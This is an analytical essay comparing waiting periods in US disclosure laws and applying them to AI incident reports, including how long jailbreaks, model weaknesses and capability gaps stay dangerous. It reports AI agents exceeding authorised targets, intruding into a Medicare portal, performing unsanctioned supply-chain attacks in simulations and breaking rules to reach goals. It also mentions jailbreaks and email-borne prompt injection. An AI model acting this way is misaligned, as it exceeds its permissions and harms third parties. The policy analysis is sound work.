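Declassification rules cover almost every kind of government secret, but some American laws set a waiting period suited to a single kind of record. California police must normally release video of a shooting within 45 days, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, names the banks that borrow from it after about two years.

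### Police recordings

California's *Assembly Bill No. 748* (2018) covers video and audio of "critical incidents", in which an officer fires a gun at someone or uses force that causes death or serious injury. Since July 2019, police may delay releasing such a recording only during an active investigation, and only if release would substantially interfere with it, for example by endangering a witness. A separate rule protects the privacy of people in the recording.

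The period starts when the agency knew, or reasonably should have known, about the incident. The agency has to prove more to justify a longer delay.

| Time since that date | What the agency must do to keep withholding |
|---|---|
| Up to 45 days | Give the person who asked a specific reason in writing and an estimated release date |
| 45 days to one year | Demonstrate that release would substantially interfere with the investigation, and reassess every 30 days |
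| More than one year | Demonstrate this by clear and convincing evidence, and keep reassessing every 30 days |

California courts take "clear and convincing" to mean highly probable. The usual standard in civil cases is more likely than not, and it presumably applies to the middle period, for which AB 748 sets no standard. If a judge thought there was a 60% chance that releasing a video would substantially interfere with an investigation, the agency could withhold the video in month six but would have to release it in month 13 on the same evidence.

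This burden of proof fits how investigations develop. In the first weeks, detectives don't yet know which witnesses matter, so accepting the agency's explanation is reasonable. After a year, they have had time to interview the witnesses, and an agency that still claims a danger should be able to say specifically what it is.

The 30-day reviews also make delay more work for the agency. The Legislature put them in the clause that covers everything after day 45, although Rains Lucia Stern St. Phalle & Silver, a law firm that represents police officers, describes them as beginning after one year. The earlier start adds about ten reviews in the first year. The current California Government Code keeps the same standards of proof.

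The law's main weakness is that the police agency makes the first decision, even when its own officer fired the gun. The law firm expects that an agency would most likely have to prove its case in court, so somebody would have to sue. A newspaper might sue, but the family of a man killed in a shooting may not have the money.

To protect someone's privacy, the agency may blur parts of a recording, as long as viewers can still understand what happened. If blurring isn't enough, the agency may withhold the recording from the public but must give it, on request, to the person whose privacy is at stake or to that person's family. An active investigation can delay even that disclosure.

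In the same 2018 text, the Legislature also set separate release dates for parts of the same document. Certain contracts between the state's health programme and hospitals became public a year after signing, but the prices stayed secret for another three years. Legislative auditors could read the full contracts in confidence from the start. An AI law could likewise set separate dates for an incident report's factual account and its technical detail.

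### Energy infrastructure

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US electricity transmission and gas pipelines, holds detailed plans that could help someone attack the power grid. It calls them Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016) revised its CEII rules after Congress passed a grid security law in 2015.

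Under FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), a company that wants this protection must explain why the material qualifies, say how long the protection should last, and justify that period. It must also separate the sensitive passages where feasible, and file a public version without them. The general location of a power station doesn't qualify for protection.

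A CEII designation lasts for up to five years, and FERC can renew it. When a designation lapses, FERC still treats the document as non-public until its CEII Coordinator decides to remove the protection. The company then gets at least five business days to comment, and FERC must give it another five business days' notice before disclosing the document.

The five-year period may not have started. FERC keeps a document non-public as soon as a company claims the protection, and says that doing so is not a ruling on the claim. If nobody asks for the document, it could stay closed without an official ever deciding that it is dangerous.

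FERC can remove a designation early if disclosure could no longer help anyone damage the energy system. This is the right test for technical detail, but the rule does not require the Coordinator to apply it on a particular date.

### Transport security

Airport security plans, screening methods and similar material are Sensitive Security Information (SSI). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, decides what qualifies. In 2006, members of the House of Representatives tried to limit this secrecy to three years.

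The House Appropriations Committee's *H. R. 5441* (2006) would have made release automatic for information that was three years old and no longer part of an active security plan or directive, unless officials decided in writing to withhold it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the White House strongly opposed this, saying it would jeopardise an important programme.

The final text, Congress' *Public Law 109–295* (2006), provides for release only on request. It protects information in current security plans and lists a dozen kinds of current information that are apparently meant to be protected too, including vulnerability assessments and confidential business information. The Secretary of Homeland Security can also keep older material secret by giving a "rational reason" in writing.

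A rational reason is easy to find, and the standard is the same for a document that is three years old as for one that is 20. The better part of the rule requires the department to send each such decision to the person who asked and to the congressional committees that set its budget. Officials may think harder about a reason if they know a committee will read it.

There is little evidence on how the three-year rule works in practice. Congress told its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check on it after a year. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007) counted 490 requests to review records between February 2006 and January 2007, but eight of those 12 months fell before the new law. Government bodies made 62% of the requests, the public made 30% under the Freedom of Information Act,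 and the rest came from lawsuits.

GAO concluded that the department had done what Congress asked. TSA's office for this information said that, on request, it releases everything at least three years old that no longer warrants protection, but an agency with no time limit could say the same. Neither TSA nor FERC appears to publish how many protections lapse or how many it extends, so outsiders can't tell whether the time limits change anything. A law on AI incident reports should require both numbers to be published every year.

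### Banks that borrow from the Federal Reserve

A bank that runs short of cash can borrow against collateral from the Federal Reserve's discount window. Banks don't want people to know they have borrowed there, because depositors may conclude that the bank is failing and withdraw their money, which could make it fail. *The Fed's Discount Window* (Ackon and Ennis, 2017) explains that central banks try to limit this stigma by keeping the loans private, while people who want to oversee the central bank keep asking for more information.

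For decades the Federal Reserve didn't name individual borrowers. HousingWire reports that the central bank released documents on its crisis-era loans on 31 March 2011, after information requests from Bloomberg and the Fox News Network. The Minneapolis Fed says the central bank contacted each affected institution beforehand.

Congress had by then passed the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to disclose future loans after two years. American Banker's *Fed Reveals Which Banks Borrowed from Discount Window* calls the delay a compromise, since the Federal Reserve had resisted naming borrowers at all. The Federal Reserve's *Quarterly Transaction Data* now gives the borrower, dates, interest rate and information about the collateral for every loan. For emergency programmes, the Federal Reserve must name borrowers one year after the programme's authorisation ends (Federal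 Reserve, 2018).

The statute sets the date for publishing central bank loans, so no official has to decide when a loan has become harmless, and a bank can't ask for a delay to avoid embarrassment. A fixed date works here because the danger of publishing too early is a run on the bank, and depositors have little reason to panic over a two-year-old loan.

In 2025, the Federal Reserve published records of its loans from the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. ABA Banking Journal (2025), a trade publication for banks, counted 3,525 transactions in that quarter. A later analysis in the same journal found that First Republic Bank accounted for most of the record borrowing that spring. First Republic had collapsed in May 2023, so naming it could no longer cause a run.

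But during the delay the public saw totals without names, and a reader could have taken them as a sign that many banks were in trouble. First Republic had announced in March 2023 that it was borrowing heavily, but outsiders could not see how much of the total was its own. A yearly count of AI incidents without names would have the same problem, because readers could not tell whether ten incidents all happened at one developer or were spread across ten, and those cases call for different responses.

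### Did banks stop borrowing?

American Banker reported that bankers expressed reluctance to use the discount window after Dodd-Frank passed, but banks kept borrowing from it. Ackon and Ennis counted more than 16,000 loans between July 2010 and June 2015, all subject to the new disclosure rule. Some were small loans taken out to test the process, so the count overstates how often banks needed money. Because the data begin with the rule, they don't show how much banks would have borrowed without it.

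Two other studies examine what happened after borrowers' names were published. From August 1932, during the Great Depression, newspapers printed lists of banks that had secretly borrowed from a federal lender. In *Managing Stigma During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Sriya Anbil compared the named banks with borrowers that the lists left out, and found that the named banks lost 5% to 7% more of their deposits. The names were published soon after the loans, during a banking crisis.

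Anya Kleymenova studied the March 2011 release in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (2016). The loans were at least a year old by then. She found that the named banks' cost of raising money fell, so investors apparently found the news reassuring. But the banks then held more cash and similar assets and fewer risky ones, perhaps to avoid needing the discount window again.

Together these studies suggest that a delay greatly reduces the harm of being named, but that companies may still change their behaviour to avoid being named. Neither tests the two-year rule, which would be hard because interest rates and the rules on how much cash banks must hold also changed in those years.

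The results apply only partly to AI companies. A bank that wants to avoid publicity can hold more cash, which makes it safer. An AI developer with the same aim could prevent incidents, which would be just as good, but it could also look for them less carefully.

### Cyber incidents at listed companies

A securities rule sets the shortest wait, giving listed companies four business days to disclose a material cyber incident. Department of Justice guidelines (2023) set out how long the Attorney General can delay that disclosure.

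The table shows the longest delays the parcel company could get if it were listed and decided on Thursday 5 March 2026 that the break-in was material. The theft of 4,000 addresses would almost certainly not qualify for any of them.

| Stage | Ends by | What the Attorney General must find |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 11 March | Nothing |
| First delay, up to 30 days | 10 April | Disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety |
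| Second delay, up to 30 days | 10 May | The risk continues |
| Final delay, up to 60 days | 9 July | Extraordinary circumstances, and a continuing risk to national security |
| Anything longer | No fixed limit | Further delay is necessary, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agrees |

The grounds for delay narrow over time, just as the burden of proof rises under AB 748. A danger to public safety justifies delay for the first 60 days but not the next 60. Any further delay requires a second agency's consent.

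The department mainly considers whether disclosing an incident would be dangerous, rather than whether the incident itself was. It says companies can typically describe an incident in general terms without creating a substantial risk. One exception is an attack that used a flaw with no patch or other reasonable defence, if disclosure could lead to more attacks. Even then, the Attorney General may delay only part of the information. For example, a company might have to disclose when an incident happened while keeping its nature secret.

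Requesting a delay doesn't change the four-day deadline unless the department grants the request, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. When a delay runs out, the company must file within four business days, even if it is still waiting for an answer to a request for more time, according to another firm, Skadden (2023). Unlike agencies holding Kennedy assassination records, which could wait for a last-minute extension from the president, a company that gets no answer in time must publish.

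Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's national security division, said in June 2024 that the department had granted delays "on a number of occasions", but gave no figure. Two of the delays became public because the companies mentioned them in their eventual disclosures.

- AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs, according to Friedman (2024), in *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident following Justice Dept. approval*. The incident affected nearly all its customers. A letter from Senator Grassley quotes the company's filing, which dates the department's two decisions to 9 May and 5 June. AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it.
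- F5, which makes software that manages and protects internet traffic, learned on 9 August 2025 that an intruder had got into its systems. It blamed a foreign state, CyberScoop reports. The department approved a delay on 12 September, according to F5 (2025), and the company disclosed the breach on 15 October, 67 days after learning of it.

Both companies disclosed within three months, so the time limits seem to work even in serious cases. But two cases can't show how often the department refuses, or whether it has ever used the final 60 days.

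Almost five weeks passed between F5's discovery of the incident and the department's decision, because the four-business-day deadline starts when the company judges an incident material. That judgment can take time for good reasons, but investors can't see when the company made it.

The securities rule doesn't apply to OpenAI, which isn't a listed company. CNA notes that all 50 states make companies notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak, but those laws generally don't cover a postal address on its own.

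### Which rules would suit an AI incident report

The biggest difference between these laws is what happens when nobody acts.

| Record | Clock starts | Basic period | To keep it secret longer | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police recordings | Agency knew or should have known | 45 days | Proof of interference, stronger after a year | Anyone who asks can get it |
| Energy infrastructure | Official designation | Up to 5 years | Renewal by an official | It stays secret |
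| Transport security | Age of the information | 3 years | A written "rational reason" | It stays secret until someone asks |
| Discount window loans | Date of the loan | About 2 years | No extension for individual banks | The Federal Reserve publishes it |
| Cyber incidents | Company decides it is material | 4 business days | A finding by the Attorney General | The company must disclose it |

The Federal Reserve's default is the best of these for AI incident reports. The regulator would publish each report on its due date unless somebody had already won an extension, and a pending request would not delay publication. The FERC rule would be the worst one to copy, because a busy office could keep every report confidential by never reviewing it. California's permanent exemption for AI incident reports at least creates no false expectation of release.

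The police rule has the best starting point for the clock. OpenAI did not discover its agent's June intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal until August. If the clock started when OpenAI reasonably should have known, a regulator could argue for a date in June, and poor monitoring would no longer give the company extra time. People would argue about what a reasonable company should have noticed, so the law should also count from actual discovery if that date is easier to establish.

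A rising burden of proof would suit the technical detail. In the parcel case, the developer could withhold the form of the forwarded request until the 45 days ended on 17 April by explaining in writing why it was dangerous. From then until 3 March of the next year, it would need evidence, such as a scan showing that other companies' download services still forwarded such requests. After that, it would have to show that serious harm was highly probable.

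This would not force a regulator to publish information that stays dangerous for decades. If a report described a method of making a weapon and the method still worked, the developer could easily meet the higher standard, since the evidence would be as strong in year ten as in year one. The developer would lose if it could say only that someone might still misuse the information.

How well the standard works depends on who applies it, though. A judge can assess a police video by watching it, but judging whether an agent's commands would still work requires technical staff and access to the developer's evidence. A member of the public who wants the report can't dispute evidence she hasn't seen, so a regulator would need its own experts to test the developer's claims.

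Several of these laws also let people with a personal stake see more than the public. AB 748 gives more access to people shown in police recordings and their families. Landowners can get detailed maps from FERC of a project that crosses their land, and they don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement. People suing over transport security can see protected material if they have a substantial need for it and pass a background check. By the same logic, the parcel company should get the technical detail at once, and its 4,000 customers should get a factual account even if an extension keeps that account from everyone else.

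The two-year delay fits one narrow purpose, naming developers that report near misses. Never publishing the name would protect the developer better, but it would stop outsiders from noticing that one company keeps having the same problem. The regulator could instead publish the lesson immediately and the name two years later, when the model involved might already be out of use. A developer would still have some reason to keep quiet, as the banks' behaviour after 2011 suggests, so the regulator should try this first with companies that have a legal duty to report.

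## How long the details of an AI incident stay dangerous

The waiting periods described so far run from four business days, for a listed company's cyber incident, to 75 years, for a few government secrets. They differ partly because some information stops being dangerous within a week and some never does. An AI incident report can contain both kinds, so one release date for the whole report will be too early for some details or too late for others.

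### Four kinds of detail

| Kind of detail | What ends the danger | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| A hole in one company's set-up | The company closes it | Hours to weeks |
| A weakness in a model | Nobody can be sure that anything has | Months to years |
| Knowledge that helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon | Almost nothing | Decades |
| Personal data | The data go out of date, which some never do | Up to a lifetime |

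In the parcel case, the guessed password is a weakness in one company's set-up, and it is useless to readers once the company changes it. The forwarding fault is similar if only the developer's own download service had the wrong settings. But if the fault lies in a product that many companies use, it stays dangerous until most of them have updated.

The agent's habit of looking for gaps is a weakness in the model, and it will probably last much longer. It may survive in older versions customers still use, in downloaded copies, and in later models the developer trains in much the same way. Other companies' models may share it, as with the transferable flaws Longpre and Appel describe.

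But describing a lasting weakness isn't always dangerous. Someone who wants an agent to look for security gaps can ask it to, so reading about the parcel agent's habit of looking for them barely helps an attacker. A jailbreak, a wording that makes a model drop its safeguards, is more dangerous to publish because a reader can copy it. The developer could publish an account of the habit immediately, even if it doesn't know how to fix it, and still withhold a jailbreak.

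Knowledge about biological and chemical weapons hardly goes out of date. German chemists first made the nerve agent sarin in 1938, and it still killed people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. If a chatbot gave someone real help with such a weapon, its answer could be as dangerous in 2060 as it is now, or more so if equipment gets cheaper. A rule that releases everything once the developer has fixed the problem would therefore fail. The developer might need only a week to stop the chatbot from giving the answer, but the answer would still work, so it should have no release date. The public could still learn that the chatbot gave the help and why its safeguards failed, because neither fact reveals how to make the weapon.

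Some personal data stay sensitive longer than others. A stolen password loses its value when the owner changes it, and a postal address when the occupant moves, but a medical diagnosis may stay sensitive for life. No single date for ending confidentiality would therefore suit all 4,000 people in the parcel case. It is easier to set a time limit for the parcel company's name. Naming a company that still has weak passwords invites a second attack, but a few weeks should be enough for the company to change them.

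### What counts as a fix for a model

A programmer repairs an ordinary software flaw by changing the faulty lines, and anyone with a copy of the program can check that the old attack no longer works. A model has no such lines to change, so its developer can instead retrain it, put a filter around it or withdraw it. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that some reported weaknesses may be impossible to fix, because attackers often have dozens or even hundreds of ways to alter an input and researchers struggle to evaluate defences for large models.

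Retraining usually means giving the model more examples of the behaviour the developer wants. This can make the bad behaviour rarer, but no test can show that it has gone. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 failures.

That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on)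 more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true, because a model may behave well in one situation and badly in another, so the 0% figure alone does not show that the problem was solved.

A filter is a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers. A developer can add one quickly, but it does not change the model itself. OpenAI describes a test of hacking skills in which AISI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters to measure what the model could do without them. AISI identified 19 events in which agents misbehaved, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Filters might have stopped some of these events, but only if they were switched on and detected what the agents were doing.

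Withdrawal works best for a closed model, which people can reach only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of such a model permanently loses the ability to withdraw it, monitor its users or improve its safeguards everywhere. Withdrawing a closed model also doesn't show whether the next model has the same weakness.

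Some weaknesses in open models don't need lasting secrecy, though. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and that people who hold the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse. A criminal with such a model doesn't need a secret jailbreak, so keeping one confidential protects almost nobody. But a weakness that lets an outsider hijack someone else's assistant, as EchoLeak did through instructions hidden in an email, stays dangerous for as long as people run the old version.

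A regulator that makes publication depend on a fix should record what kind of fix the developer made and which version it tested, because "fixed" could mean anything from a new filter to a new model.

### Do weaknesses return in later models?

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an agent breaks rules to reach its goal. The newer model broke rules less often in five families and more often in four. With only 40 scenarios, some of these differences may be due to chance, and the paper mainly emphasizes the increases in the Grok and GPT families.

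Improvements in a model's resistance to attack can also disappear quickly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to test three Anthropic models. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1, a minor update, lost most of the gain. The weakest area also changed with each version, from operational and technical requests in Opus 4.8 to requests for information in Fable 5 and requests where persuasion worked in Fable 5.1. The study concludes that a safety test's results apply only to the version tested. If a regulator had published the details of an attack because Fable 5 resisted it, the attack might have worked again after the update.

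*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the security of code that models write. When each model had 50 attempts, the gap between working code and secure code widened and then narrowed over successive versions in the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families. Someone who compared only the oldest and newest versions would have missed the setback. These weaknesses are in the code the models write, so the study is only indirect evidence about attacks on the models themselves.

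However, there is good evidence that jailbreaks become less effective over time. *JailMeter* (2026) tested a range of jailbreak methods and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same model family. Developers can train against published methods, which may explain part of the decline. If so, publishing an attack after a reasonable wait may help make it obsolete.

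A jailbreak's exact wording may stop being dangerous sooner than the general weakness behind it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even models with the same training can fail on different prompts. In one experiment on small models, changing the safety-training data cut average vulnerability from 0.49 to 0.25, although the researchers had predicted an increase. A retrained model may therefore resist wording that worked on its predecessor, but the developer can't safely assume so without testing.

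Keeping the general type of weakness secret achieves little. Bieringer and colleagues note that public catalogues already list the main types, and that reports are most useful for showing which ones attackers use. They propose that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which gives developers time to adapt. But each batch would need a fixed date, or batching could become another reason to wait, as OpenAI's habit of reporting several incidents together did.

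On each review date, a regulator could try the withheld wording of an attack on the main models then in use. It could publish the wording if the attack failed on all of them, even with small changes in phrasing. This would be a much better test than asking the original developer whether it had fixed the problem.

### The four-month lag of open models

Some details of an incident describe what a model can do, such as how the parcel agent got from a download service into another company's server without help. People often argue that such details soon stop being worth keeping secret, because freely available models will have the same abilities. Uren (2026) argued in a cybersecurity newsletter in June that advances in open models had made moot the debate over Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access.

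Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must outscore the closed one.

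If the parcel agent used one of the best models available on 3 March, an open model might match its general ability by early July, or by early September on the stricter test. After that, a developer would gain little from hiding that an agent could carry out such a break-in.

But the four-month figure is an average over many tests, and open models can take longer to catch up on particular skills. AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gave six to seven months in October. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

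The gap may be wider still for turning a suspected flaw into a working attack, the skill that matters most. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open model came close to Mythos at this, although GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common type of flaw. The hacking figures also don't extend to biology or chemistry, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests.

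Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers don't always release their best models. The second reason matters a lot for incident reports, because the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only. Outsiders may need much longer than four months to match a model that its developer never released.

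The figure's main limitation is that it measures ability, while many secrets in an incident report are facts. An open model might be capable enough to find the forwarding fault, but it won't do so until someone tells it to examine that service. A victim's medical records also remain unsafe to publish, however capable open models become.

Some details may become more dangerous when open models catch up. A reader without much skill could give a report to a downloaded model that has no safeguards and ask it to carry out the attack. The time open models take to catch up is therefore a reason to limit secrecy about what a model can do in computer security to perhaps a year, but not a reason to publish a vulnerability that companies haven't fixed.

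### How quickly the lessons go stale

Secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts, because other developers can use a lesson only while they still build and run similar systems. Epoch AI's table of release dates shows how short that period can be. OpenAI released five main versions of its flagship model from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, an average of 65 days apart. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 82 days apart. OpenAI's first six misalignment reports came out a median of 114 days after discovery, so the next model could already be out when a typical report was published.

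Capabilities change quickly too. AISI measures the hacking tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If that pace continued, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. A warning delayed by a year about an agent that could complete one-hour tasks might then reach readers whose agents could complete nearly six-hour tasks. Two newer models had beaten the trend by May, though AISI cautions against treating any one benchmark as a precise measure.

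Lessons about training methods may stay useful for the shortest time. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a proposal for regulators to keep a list of high-risk or banned training approaches and update it after a sufficiently worrying incident report. A developer that had already trained its next model would learn of the problem too late to avoid it.

An organisation can report an incident while its lessons are still useful. After agents misbehaved in one of its tests, AISI published an account before finishing its investigation and promised to share more as it learned more. It said it looks for such behaviour so that people can understand and address it before more capable models are widely used.

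Some lessons, such as the one about the six-hour gap between the alert and the response in the parcel case, outlast any one model.

### A simple model of when to publish

A small calculation can show how these two kinds of ageing interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that publishing an incident's details on day *t* causes harm of

H(t) = H0 × 2^(−t/h)

where H0 is the harm from publishing on day 0 and *h* is the half-life of the danger, the number of days it takes to fall by half. Publication also brings a benefit of *b* a day until day T, when the lesson is out of date. The net value of publishing on day *t* is therefore b × (T − t) − H(t).

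Waiting one more day gives up *b* but makes publication slightly safer. Waiting pays as long as

H0 × (ln 2 / h) × 2^(−t/h) > b

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Let H0 be 100, *b* be 0.5 and T be 365 days. If the half-life is 30 days, waiting a day at the start avoids about 2.3 units of harm and costs only 0.5. The saving shrinks each day and falls to 0.5 on about day 66, which is the best day to publish.

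If the half-life is 365 days, waiting the first day reduces the harm from publishing by only 0.19, which is less than the harm the delay causes. Each further day of waiting helps even less, so the choice is between publishing at once and never publishing.

| Day of publication | Net value, 30-day half-life | Net value, 365-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 66 | 127.7 | 61.3 |
| 180 | 90.9 | 21.5 |
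| 365 | 0.0 | −50.0 |
| Never | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With these numbers, publishing the long-lived detail at once is better than never publishing it. For a weapon recipe, never publishing would be better. If H0 were 10,000 and the half-life 50 years, immediate publication would do far more harm than the lesson could ever be worth, and waiting a year would hardly reduce the danger.

In this model, a delay is never the best choice if the half-life of the danger is more than about 69% of the lesson's useful life, or 253 days here. This is surprising, because people tend to respond to a lasting danger by setting a long delay. A long delay makes sense only if the lesson lasts much longer. If the lesson stayed useful for ten years, the half-life were one year and H0 were 1,000, the best date would be almost two years after the incident. A warning about one version of a chatbot probably won't stay useful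 for ten years, though old government files interest historians for at least that long.

The model also supports setting separate publication dates for the layers of a report. Suppose the factual account carries 5 of the 100 units of harm and 0.4 units of the daily benefit, and the technical detail carries the rest. With a 30-day half-life, the developer should publish the account immediately and the technical detail on about day 134. This schedule produces a net value of about 160, compared with 128 for publishing everything on day 66.

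### What the model leaves out

Danger can drop suddenly instead of fading gradually. In the parcel case, it might stay at 100 until the company closed the hole on day 40, then drop to 5. Publishing on day 40 would be worth 157.5 units, compared with only 63 on day 39. An event trigger suits this kind of detail much better than a date chosen in advance, provided someone independent confirms that the hole is closed. The danger could also rise again if a later version of a model lost its resistance to an old attack.

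Nobody knows the values of H0 and *h* when an incident happens. The developer usually has the best information about both, but it has a reason to exaggerate them, since higher estimates can justify a later publication date. The model doesn't distinguish between the people who benefit from a lesson and those who suffer from an attack, so a date could have positive net value and still be unfair to a small company that couldn't protect itself in time. The model also assumes the incident has already been reported, so it leaves out any effect of the date on companies' willingness to report or on the speed of repairs.

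It also treats each report as if nobody had published anything else. Readers with AI tools can easily combine sources. In the parcel case, the developer might say that a download service forwarded requests, the service's maker might list a repaired setting in its update notes, and SAFE might publish a test for that setting. None of these documents would contain the attack, but a model that read all three might reconstruct it.

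AI can already do something similar with a single source. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each cost roughly $1,000. Code fixes reveal more than an ordinary factual account would, but leaving an agent's exact commands out of a report may protect people less than it used to.

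The harm from a new report depends partly on what is already public. A detail that would be harmless in a first report may supply the last missing step of an attack in a third. A reviewer should read each draft alongside earlier reports, published tests and update notes. The reviewer could also give all of this to a capable model in a closed environment and see whether it can work out what the draft withholds. If it can, the draft needs further cuts or a later publication date. A failure would show only that this model couldn't do it, and a better one might succeed a few months after publication.
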